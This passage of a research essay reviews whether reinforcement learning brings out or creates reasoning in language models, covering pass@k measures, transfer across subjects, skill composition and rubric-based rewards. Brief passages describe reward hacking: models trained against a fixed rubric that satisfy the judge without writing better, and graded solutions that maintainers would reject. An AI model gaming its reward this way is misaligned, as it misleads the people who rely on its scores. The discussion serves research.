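Pass@k counts a right answer reached by bad reasoning as a success. This matters a lot on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that correct answers could be lucky guesses. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests. They also read the traces for the hardest problems that each model had solved. Of the 25 school word problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one valid solution. On AIME, they removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning. Of the six remaining hard problems they could judge, five had at least one valid solution.

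Judging a trace is not always straightforward, however. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's AIME answers as examples of correct reasoning. In one, about the possessions of a town's 900 residents, the model abandons two failed attempts and then finds a valid equation. But it miscalculates the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and the sum of 437 and twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. The method is sound, but a strict marker would reject the solution because of the arithmetic.

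Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such cases explain why base models appear to catch up. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with its DAPO-trained version, and had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek judge each trace several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was largest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

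The trained model did not have an advantage on every benchmark. On two easier collections, the base model solved the problems correctly within a few attempts, which left little room for improvement. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, probably because many of its questions are about physics and need free-form answers, while DAPO's training used mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Another weakness is the judge, a small model that makes mistakes. It learned from DeepSeek's reasoning traces, so it may favour the longer and more explicit style of a trained model. Wen and colleagues checked some of its hardest verdicts by hand and reported results under lenient, majority and strict voting, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

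They also prove a theorem about why rewarding answers alone should improve the reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does, and $p_c$ the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group, GRPO gives sound attempts an average advantage of

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. For example, if 20% of attempts are sound, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, sound attempts average about +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. The theorem is a version of the earlier result that reward favours whichever method succeeds more often. It explains how training makes sound reasoning more common on the training problems, but it would hold equally well if the base model already had all the sound reasoning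 there was to find.

The correction therefore weakens the claim that training shrinks a model's abilities more than it weakens the claim that training mostly brings them out. In a rerun of DAPO's recipe, the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning began rising within the first few steps, before the model had much time to discover anything new.

### Longer training

Another objection is that the training runs in these comparisons were too short and too narrow. In NVIDIA's ProRL project, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They periodically reset the reference copy that limits how far the model can drift. They reported that the trained model solved puzzles the starting model could not, and suspected that earlier studies had stopped before real exploration began.

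Wu and colleagues, including four of ProRL's eight authors, later tested ProRL's models with far more attempts: 4,096 or 8,192 for mathematics, and up to 16,384 for some puzzles. They recorded whether the starting model, the trained model, both or neither solved each question at least once.

| Trained model | Both solved | Only the trained model | Only the starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
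| ProRL, second version (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. The imbalance is clear for ProRL, but Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses could easily be chance, since results on a few questions would also differ between two samples from the same model. Most of ProRL's 48 gains were outside mathematics, and on three kinds of puzzle it still led at the largest number of attempts tested. This supports the project's original claim, but on a much smaller scale than its one-attempt scores suggest.

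Results on individual puzzles show why both sides can cite the same models. On a hard version of graph colouring, where neighbouring points in a network must get different colours, ProRL succeeded 96% of the time on the first attempt and its starting model 12%. Both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts, so by the definition above the improvement is entirely elicitation. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

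Wu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the same mathematics problems and found that supervised fine-tuning preserved coverage better than DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. Fine-tuning kept or increased coverage on all six collections, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored 41% and fine-tuning 36% with one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts DAPO scored 55% and fine-tuning 67%. Demonstrations can teach a model unfamiliar solutions, while reinforcement learning can only use solutions that the model produces.

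They also cite *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study by Shao, Li and colleagues, as evidence that models can benefit even from rewards that are noisy or unrelated to the right answer. A meaningless reward contains no information about the problems, so if it improves accuracy, training must have strengthened something the model already tended to do. A gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence of a new ability, at least without a control run that uses meaningless rewards.

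*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers similar evidence from short training runs. It examines 29 school word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training, when it always chose its likeliest next token, but solved after training. The original model solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts. The paper concludes that short training mostly teaches the model a format that draws out existing ability, while longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

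### Combining skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that the benchmarks are at fault, because if the base model already does fairly well given enough attempts, few problems are left for training to make solvable. They designed a task where they knew exactly what the model had learned beforehand. The model had to predict what a function would do to a string of letters. For example, if $f$ reverses a string and $g$ puts it in capitals, then $g(f(x))$ turns "abc" into "CBA".

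The model first learned the individual functions by ordinary next-token training. Reinforcement learning on simple combinations then enabled it to solve combinations it had never seen, including longer chains of functions than any in its training. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data did not produce these abilities, and neither did reinforcement learning on the individual functions, which made the model better at each one but did not teach it to combine them.

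This last result may explain why models tested in *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical generalisation, seldom solved problems that required two skills together, even though reinforcement learning on each skill separately usually brought accuracy on it above 69%. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on combined tasks improves the individual skills, but that practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. Developers who want models to combine skills should therefore train them on tasks that require it.

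Rewarding combinations does not always work either. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the combined problems chained several calculations, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts when the model had first seen worked examples with two, but it brought no improvement when the model had seen only the separate calculations. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

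The base model's initial success rate could account for the difference. A model that can sometimes combine two functions gets a reward to learn from, while one that starts with chains of three to five may never succeed. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports results consistent with this explanation. On chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy, even with twice the usual budget. After a supervised warm-up on combinations, the model started at about 40% and reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%, so most of the gain came from the warm-up.

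A model can get some way beyond its training problems by combining steps it already knows. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied the arithmetic game Countdown, representing each solution as a tree with smaller calculations as its branches. Models trained only by reinforcement learning solved problems with more numbers than they had practised on, and with tree shapes they had never seen. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on some lopsided trees with the same number of steps. A fully general method of combining steps should not depend so much on the shape of the solution.

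### Watching a new procedure form

The most detailed evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new reasoning strategies comes from an experiment with an artificial language. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on chains of single rewriting steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter, and was rewarded only for reaching the right letter in the right format. Because the researchers wrote all the rules and generated all the pretraining text, they could classify every step the model took.

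Answers were also limited to 256 tokens. On the harder problems, even the shortest solution that took one step at a time was too long, so the model needed shortcuts. With 1,024 attempts at each, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of the 80 test problems and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts.

For about the first 5,000 rounds, training mostly improved the single steps. The model then began to merge steps, for instance going straight from "bae" to "a", and by about round 12,500 merged steps outnumbered single ones. Later it also learned to make two independent replacements at once. It kept reusing the shortcuts it had found, none of which had been among the single steps in pretraining. Most of them were valid, even though the reward did not check the steps.

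The researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which learns only from correct attempts, like the simplest method in the parity experiment. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning learned faster at first but then levelled off. It tried many shortcuts, but many were invalid, because when an attempt succeeds by luck, the training reinforces its bad steps along with its good ones. GRPO also learns from failed attempts. If an invalid shortcut appears more often in failed attempts than in successful ones on the same problem, the update makes it less likely. This partly answers Karpathy's complaint about rewarding wrong turns, as long as those wrong turns sometimes cause failures.

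With more than 256 tokens, the base model could have solved some of these problems one step at a time, so some of its failures reflect inefficiency rather than inability. The shortcuts also combine rules the model had already learned. Still, the finding contradicts the view that reinforcement learning can only choose among complete solutions that the base model already produces at a practical rate. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying logical circuits. It learned shortcuts that carried over to new variables, and after training it could solve problems in 16 attempts that it had rarely solved in 1,024 before.

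*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) also describes a model that, after training in stages, completely solved an artificial family of problems requiring an unfamiliar strategy. All these successes come from small models on tasks where researchers could arrange a path of partial successes. Studies of existing benchmarks, which mostly find that training brings out abilities the base model already had, use larger models but have much less control over what those models already knew. These findings are compatible if reinforcement learning can combine familiar steps into new procedures but has little opportunity to do so in the usual training on mathematics.

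### Whether imitation holds models back

Steven Byrnes holds that language models still get most of their ability from imitating human text. The coverage comparisons fit this view. The abilities that reinforcement learning draws out came largely from pretraining, and the most reliable way to widen coverage in these experiments was to train the model on worked solutions or a stronger model's traces, which is also imitation.

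Han and colleagues argue in a position paper that imitation limits the models. They think that training a model to predict text rewards it for exploiting surface patterns, and that later reinforcement learning cannot easily undo the habits this creates. In their tests with obscure programming languages, mentioned earlier, they included the full rules and worked examples in the Brainf**k prompt. The language has only eight commands, but models averaged 12% on simple tasks such as printing two letters or sorting five items. In Befunge, where programs run across a two-dimensional grid, they averaged 29%.

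OpenAI's o1, the only model in the test with extensive reasoning training, did far better than the others in Brainf**k, printing two-letter words correctly 65.5% of the time. But it sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time. In Befunge, the other unfamiliar language, GPT-4o matched or beat o1 on every task, and both scored zero on computing factorials and Fibonacci numbers.

These results are from early 2025, and coding agents have since found another way to solve such problems. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) revisits the question with beginner-level problems in four such languages, including Brainf**k and a later version of Befunge. With metaprogramming, an agent writes a program in a language it knows well, and that program generates code in the unfamiliar one. This is a sensible approach that a human programmer might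 also take, but it makes the test less informative about the original question, because an agent can succeed without learning to think in the new language.

As a remedy, Han and colleagues propose using rewards from the beginning. They trained two systems to play Go on a small board. One learned from rewards alone, while the other first imitated games by the top 100 players and then learned from rewards, with a penalty for drifting from what it had imitated. The rewards-only system won 66% of games against the other when the penalty was mild and 92% when it was strict. These results show the harm from the penalty more than any harm from imitation. The researchers say the two approaches could end up equally good without the penalty and with unlimited training, and some recent recipes for language models have dropped the penalty.

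In their experiment with language, a small Qwen model had to identify perpendicular vectors. Reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy on new problems from 89% to 93%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on questions and answers without reasoning, it got every training problem right but only 80% of the new ones. It had learned to answer immediately, so it wrote no steps for reinforcement learning to improve. Imitating bare answers can evidently do harm, though imitating worked reasoning had the opposite effect for Yue and Wu and their colleagues. Ordinary pretraining text contains both bare answers and worked reasoning.

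Han and colleagues accept that learning language from rewards alone is impractical. They propose training first on artificial tasks that use few symbols, then transferring the reasoning to language. Nobody yet knows which tasks would produce reasoning that transfers.

### If most of it is elicitation

If the third premise is largely right for today's methods, the practical consequences depend on how rare the elicited behaviour was. A base model that solves a problem once in a billion attempts has the ability to solve it, but not in a useful sense. Finding the solution would take a billion traces on average. At 10,000 tokens each, that is 10 trillion tokens, about two thirds as many as DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on. Someone would also need a checker to recognise the correct trace.

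Reinforcement learning could not bring out such a solution directly either. Even if DeepSeek-R1-Zero had made all 5.3 million of its attempts on that one problem, the chance of at least one success would have been only about 0.5%. The base model therefore limits how far training can reach in practice unless easier problems provide a path, but the limit is not fixed.

Improving the base model can move that limit a long way. In the earlier twenty-step problem, raising the success rate for each step from 35% to 70% makes the full solution about a million times more common, from once in 1.3 billion attempts to once in 1,250. Reinforcement learning then has correct solutions to learn from. If better pretraining keeps delivering such improvements, training that only brings out existing abilities will still produce much more capable models. If it doesn't, developers will depend on the less proven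 ability of reinforcement learning to build new procedures out of old ones, and progress could slow even if that training works as well as before.

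## Whether trained reasoning carries over to tasks without automatic checks

Even if reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, it could still lead to general reasoning, as long as training on a few subjects brings out abilities that are useful everywhere. The sceptics' fourth premise is that the gains stay close to tasks that software can check, and so don't extend to most of the intellectual work people do.

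### What carrying over can mean

Suppose a developer trains a model on competition mathematics. The training could carry over to:

- new problems of a trained kind, such as next year's competition;
- new subjects with checkable answers, such as physics questions, logic puzzles or programs that must pass tests;
- work whose quality no program can check, such as a short story, medical advice or a company's strategy.

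Success at one kind of transfer is weak evidence of success at another. A model that does well in next year's mathematics competition has not just memorised answers, but its method may work only on competition problems. A model that also improves at physics has learned something broader, although problems in both subjects have short answers reached by calculation. Transfer to work without automatic checks, such as writing stories, is the hardest to measure because researchers have as much difficulty judging the results as trainers do.

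The gains from training clearly carry over to new problems of the same kind. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, accuracy on competition problems outside the training set rose by a little over half as much as accuracy on the training problems. Researchers disagree about whether the gains also carry over to new subjects and to tasks without automatic checks.

### The early sceptics

Aidan McLaughlin wrote *The Problem with Reasoners* around November 2024, about two months after OpenAI announced o1. In his view, models like o1 "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training". Reinforcement learning works well in chess because every game has a clear result. At school, he had wondered how to train a system to write philosophy essays. He thought one rewarded with a teacher's grades could never surpass the teacher, and he still knew of no better reward.

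McLaughlin's evidence came from the first reasoning models. OpenAI's own comparison showed that o1-preview, which cost six times as much as GPT-4o, was worse at personal writing and no better at editing. McLaughlin also asked DeepSeek's early reasoning model and an ordinary Claude model for a haiku, and could not tell from their traces which one had been trained to reason. Nathan Lambert, a specialist in this kind of training, had said that a model's results on normal tests "have totally tanked" after some reinforcement learning.

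One haiku is weak evidence, and another of McLaughlin's points is out of date. He observed that o1's traces stopped at around 10,000 tokens, whereas a chess program can search for as long as its user likes. OpenAI's researchers told him that more reinforcement learning would fix this, and Ord guesses that o3 was writing about a million tokens on long tasks the following year. McLaughlin also feared that such training would produce a model that could only do mathematics. The worry was reasonable, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero had become worse than its base model at following instructions, but later experiments show that this loss is avoidable. He still expected transformative AI soon and wanted developers to build larger models.

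Thane Ruthenis made a similar prediction in *A Bear Case* in March 2025, writing that training models to reason "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". He allowed that longer traces and feedback from other models might help, but expected a gain of fixed size. He also suggested that models can seem better at open-ended work than they are because the person brainstorming with them picks out the good ideas and finds a sensible reading of the vague ones. The person makes only a few choices, but the result depends on them. Ruthenis thought a model working alone would pick the good ideas no more often than chance.

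### Covering skills one at a time

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that developers pay for RL environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, whereas people do not have to rehearse every program they might one day need. He argues that if models will soon learn such skills on the job, this training is pointless, and if they will not, AGI is not close. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the effort to the era of expert systems, when programmers turned experts' knowledge into code. Developers now pay experts to write questions and worked answers instead.

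One reply is that the environments are meant to help produce an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn properly. Patel answers that such a researcher would not need to practise making PowerPoint slides. Another reply is that teaching a common skill once, during training, takes less work than teaching it again for every user. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, but thinks most jobs depend on company-specific skills. He recalls a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher said that a model could easily learn this with training. But a laboratory can hire a person without first building a training pipeline, and the next laboratory will have different tasks.

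The purchases of environments are weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A company that expects general learning in three years still has to satisfy its customers now. Developers who believe that broad training leads to general skill, as Dario Amodei does by analogy with GPT-2, also need many environments. Better evidence would be how much practice each new skill takes, and whether that amount falls as a model masters more skills. Developers could measure this, but they publish little about their environments.

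Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that Mechanize, which sells reinforcement learning environments, describes each one as a week's work by one engineer to fix one failure in a leading model. He has seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning generalises more broadly than this, and thinks developers would have shown it if they could. The lack of published results is only weak evidence against broader generalisation, because the industry keeps its training methods secret.

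Reed's stronger argument is that models have nothing to practise on for most kinds of work. The internet contains many actual programs, but only descriptions and advice for most other jobs. He compares learning from these to training a chess system on commentary instead of games. Even for programs, automatic checks may not measure what matters. Reed cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

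Defenders of scaling reply that covering skills one after another may be enough. A developer finds a valuable skill that models lack, builds environments for it, adds them to the next training run and repeats the process. The higher prices that Barber and Denain reported imply that each task costs about 4,400 dollars to build and train on. At that price, an occupation that needed 10,000 tasks would cost 44 million dollars, and a thousand such occupations would cost 44 billion, a large but not impossible amount for the industry. However, the figure of 10,000 is an assumption, and Patel would object that no fixed list of tasks could cover a job, because the tasks differ between companies and from one day to the next.

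A system built this way could do a large share of existing jobs. But if it needed new training environments for each unfamiliar kind of problem, it would not have general reasoning in the sense used here. It would also not be AGI, because it could not learn new work by itself.

A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests two ways that training on many separate tasks could lead to general ability. With enough varied environments, a model might learn to handle new situations by exploring and taking notes, much as pretraining on enough text gave models common sense. Alternatively, the whole operation could be the learner, with thousands of copies of a model finding where they fail, building environments for the missing skills and retraining. It might need a thousand times as much experience as a person, but could still learn faster because so many copies would be gathering it.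 The commenter concedes that this would not work for a skill like winning a war, because a thousand copies cannot practise in a thousand wars.

The first suggestion implies that training on some subjects should already help with others, which researchers have tested in small models.

### Training on one subject and testing on others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected 92,000 problems with automatic checks in six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables of data. In the simulation problems, the model must work out what a program will output, or what input it received, without running it. They trained Qwen2.5 base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time, then tested each model on all six.

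Training on other subjects improved the model's performance in mathematics, programming and science. Its performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless it had trained on the same subject. Even in mathematics and programming, the gains were mostly on easier tests. They were considerably smaller on the harder AIME and LiveCodeBench, and close to zero on the hardest puzzles.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had seen a lot of mathematics, programming and science in pretraining, so reinforcement learning on almost anything could bring out what they already knew in those subjects. In the other subjects, on this account, the models had to learn more. This hypothesis fits the earlier evidence that even meaningless rewards can improve mathematics scores. If it is right, a model that gets better at programming after training on mathematics may not have learned a general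 way of reasoning.

The researchers then trained models on the full collection. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 39%, including partial credit, on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. Three other models of the same size, trained mainly on mathematics or science, scored 1% or less. The broadly trained model also solved zebra puzzles that its base model did not solve even with many attempts. On AIME, however, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained model at 64 attempts.

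Across 17 tests, the broadly trained model averaged 43%, and the best of the other three averaged 35%. But 15 of those tests were in the six subjects it had trained on. On the other two, a test of following instructions and a mixed collection called LiveBench, it scored 36% and 19%, slightly below one of the other models, which scored 40% and 20%. In a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, broad training made almost no difference to following instructions but gave a lead of more than five points on LiveBench. Broad training therefore clearly helped in the subjects it covered, but there was only slight evidence of a wider benefit, and only in the larger model.

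The choice of problems within a subject also mattered. Training on harder mathematics problems instead of an unfiltered mixture raised AIME accuracy from 16% to 22%, but lowered accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, from 82% to 73%. Developers who select hard problems to get the most out of each attempt may therefore reduce transfer to easier tasks in other subjects. Training on all six subjects together did about as well in each subject as training on that subject alone, or better.

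### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved in other areas. Gains in mathematics carried over better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by supervised fine-tuning.

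One study directly compared imitation with reinforcement learning by training two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the same set of mathematics problems. One version imitated correct traces written by a larger model, and the other learned by GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward for right answers.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned on traces | Reinforcement learning |
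|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Recognising false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved the model's results on all twelve tests in the study, including these six, so the loss of other abilities that worried McLaughlin is not inevitable. Fine-tuning achieved better coverage within mathematics in Wu and colleagues' comparison, but in this study it did far more damage outside mathematics.

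Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. Reinforcement learning mainly affected words that connect steps of an argument, such as "But" and "So". Fine-tuning changed the probabilities of many more words, including some unrelated to the task.

The gains over the base model are harder to interpret. Both methods raised the planning score from 11% to more than 65%, although neither used planning problems in training. The jump is so large that the base model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Any training that teaches a base model to answer questions can therefore look like transfer of reasoning.

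### Changing the questions and the reward separately

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful experiment on tasks without automatic checks. Earlier comparisons of mathematics training with chat training changed both the questions and the reward, so they could not show which of the two mattered. Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on sets of 5,000 prompts with the same training algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions on many subjects from the web, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a preference model, a network trained on human preferences that scored the whole response without seeing the correct answer.

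The quality of responses to open-ended requests was measured with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In both benchmarks, a judge model compares the tested model's responses with another model's, and the score is how often the tested model wins.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
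| Mathematics, preference model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web questions, answer check | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Web questions, preference model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, preference model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics with an answer check raised the AlpacaEval score from 4% to 30%, so it improves open-ended responses. Part of this gain may again come from a base model learning to answer properly. Training on chat raised the score to 61%, and adding more checked questions did not close the gap, as another team's model trained with an answer check on 46 times as many web questions also scored 30%. This supports a moderate version of Ruthenis's prediction, in which checked training helps with open-ended work but levels off well below what direct training achieves.

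Training on chat improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, even though the preference model was never given a right answer. An analysis of the mistakes on MATH500 showed that the model made fewer reasoning errors, so the improvement was not just in how it presented its answers. Accuracy on MATH500 rose to 76% with only 1,000 chat prompts. Much of the improvement in mathematics in these short runs therefore does not depend on mathematics problems or on rewards for right answers, which is further evidence that training elicits abilities the model already had. Training with the answer check still scored slightly higher on AIME, which has the hardest problems.

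A developer can also combine the two kinds of training. Yin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with an answer check and then on chat with the preference model. It scored 83% on MATH500 and 80% on Arena-Hard, slightly better than either kind of training alone. But it scored only 49% on AlpacaEval, so the combination had a drawback.

The main weakness is that one model judged responses from a model trained to score well with another, and the two scoring models may favour qualities that people do not. With a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 22% for chat training and 9% for mathematics training, although their order stayed the same. The models also answered without a separate reasoning mode and in at most 3,072 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how habits learned in very long traces would affect open-ended work.

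### Rubrics and model judges

If reasoning trained on automatically checked tasks carries over only partly to unchecked ones, developers need a reward for the unchecked tasks themselves. One option is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to grade each response. This method assumes that recognising good work is easier than producing it.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested that idea on short fiction. Let $\bar{G}$ be the average quality of a single story by a model, and $\bar{V}^{(N)}$ the average quality of the story that the same model picks as the best of $N$. The model has a generation-verification gap if, for some $N$,

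$$\bar{V}^{(N)}-\bar{G}>0.$$

If Ruthenis is right that models pick good ideas no more often than chance, the stories a model chooses should beat its ordinary ones only half the time. Motwani and colleagues had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters write several stories for each prompt and compare every pair. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories better than the ordinary ones more than half the time, even when the models chose from only two. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model. So these models can choose among their own stories better than chance, at least as judged by a stronger model, but recognising a promising line of research may be much harder.

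The gap also weakens McLaughlin's argument about the teacher. A teacher can often recognise an essay better than any she could write, so a pupil who learns from her grades can surpass her as a writer, though the quality of her judgement limits how far the pupil can improve.

A model trained against a fixed rubric quickly learns to satisfy the judge without writing much better. In experiments by Motwani and colleagues, the reward rose almost to its maximum while the win rate against the original model levelled off at about 55 to 65%. DeepSeek had earlier run into the same problem with its preference rewards.

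Their solution changes the reward in two ways. First, a frozen copy of the original model compares the stories in a group with one another instead of giving each a score. If $y_{i\succ j}$ is 1 when the judge prefers story $i$ to story $j$ and 0 otherwise, then in a group of $G$ stories, story $i$ earns

$$R_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}y_{i\succ j},$$

which is the share of the other stories that it beats. This reward cannot reach its maximum for every story, because as the model improves, so do the stories it has to beat. Second, training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With five criteria in use, the newest counts for 50% and each of the others for 12.5%. By the time the model has found a way to exploit one criterion, the reward has moved on to another.

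With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. It reached a win rate of about 75% against the original model on one fiction test, and human judges preferred its stories 70.5% of the time. It also improved on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. The benefit was much smaller on another writing test, where the model scored 80.9, compared with 80.3 after training with a fixed rubric and 77.0 before training.

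These results show that reinforcement learning can improve work that can't be checked automatically, without human feedback on each response, but not how much it can improve it. The frozen judge does not get better as the writer does, and the rubric has a limited number of criteria. Ruthenis's prediction of a fixed-size gain could still be right, even if the gain is larger than earlier methods achieved. Beating a small model's original stories 70% of the time is also far short of writing as well as a good novelist.

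Model judges may not recognise very good writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that ordinary model judges, and rubrics generated by models, consistently underrate expert human writing relative to fluent machine prose. Training a model against such a judge would teach it to write worse. The paper proposes learning a reward from examples of expert writing, which could help in fields with enough examples. But it would not give developers a way to reward work that is better than any of those examples.

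### Ruthenis's predictions and the record

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis wrote that he mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2025, though he allowed that it might take years. But he did not expect longer traces to lead to "math being solved". If they did, he wrote, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might be wrong.

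Models have since improved rapidly on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, after Ruthenis wrote, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the news site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had fixed errors in many FrontierMath problems in between. But those errors alone can't explain the rise, since a model that could solve every problem would have scored about 50% even if half the original answers had been wrong.

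This result falls short of solving mathematics. Someone else chose each FrontierMath problem and knew it had a definite answer, but mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking and invent concepts to answer them. Ruthenis anticipated this distinction, and he doubted that faster checking of conjectures would transform even mathematics, because such advances are not easy to verify. The result fits his view that reinforcement learning works where answers are checkable, although the condition in his proviso is now much closer to being met.

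Results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to reconcile with his prediction that trained models would be reliable in fixed environments and fail outside them. The test puts a model into unfamiliar interactive games without explaining the rules or the goal, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best leading model scored about 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. That September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% on another harness, which had features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

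This is good evidence against a strict reading of the prediction. It would be stronger if outsiders knew how many similar games the model was trained on, since developers can train for a type of game just as they do for a type of office work. The games also have exact scores, as FrontierMath does, so neither result tests Ruthenis's central prediction, which is about work that can't be easily verified. The evidence above on that prediction comes mostly from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

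Other parts of his forecast are hard to score. He expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, but he was thinking of models with much larger pretraining runs. He also expected OpenAI to use the name GPT-5 for a combination of existing products. He predicted "meaningless benchmark jumps" as well, so a high benchmark score alone cannot prove him wrong. His main practical forecast, that language models will be useful tools but not broadly capable agents, extends into the 2030s.

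The recent scores are also limited as evidence about reasoning-trace training, because a new flagship model can differ from its predecessor in pretraining, reasoning-trace training, inference compute and tooling, all of which affect the score. In the ARC-AGI-3 harness comparison, which used the same model in both tests, changing the tooling raised the score by 37 points. The published scores do not show how much of the earlier rise, from 0.5% to 62.7%, came from reinforcement learning.

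## Whether the process can become open-ended self-improvement

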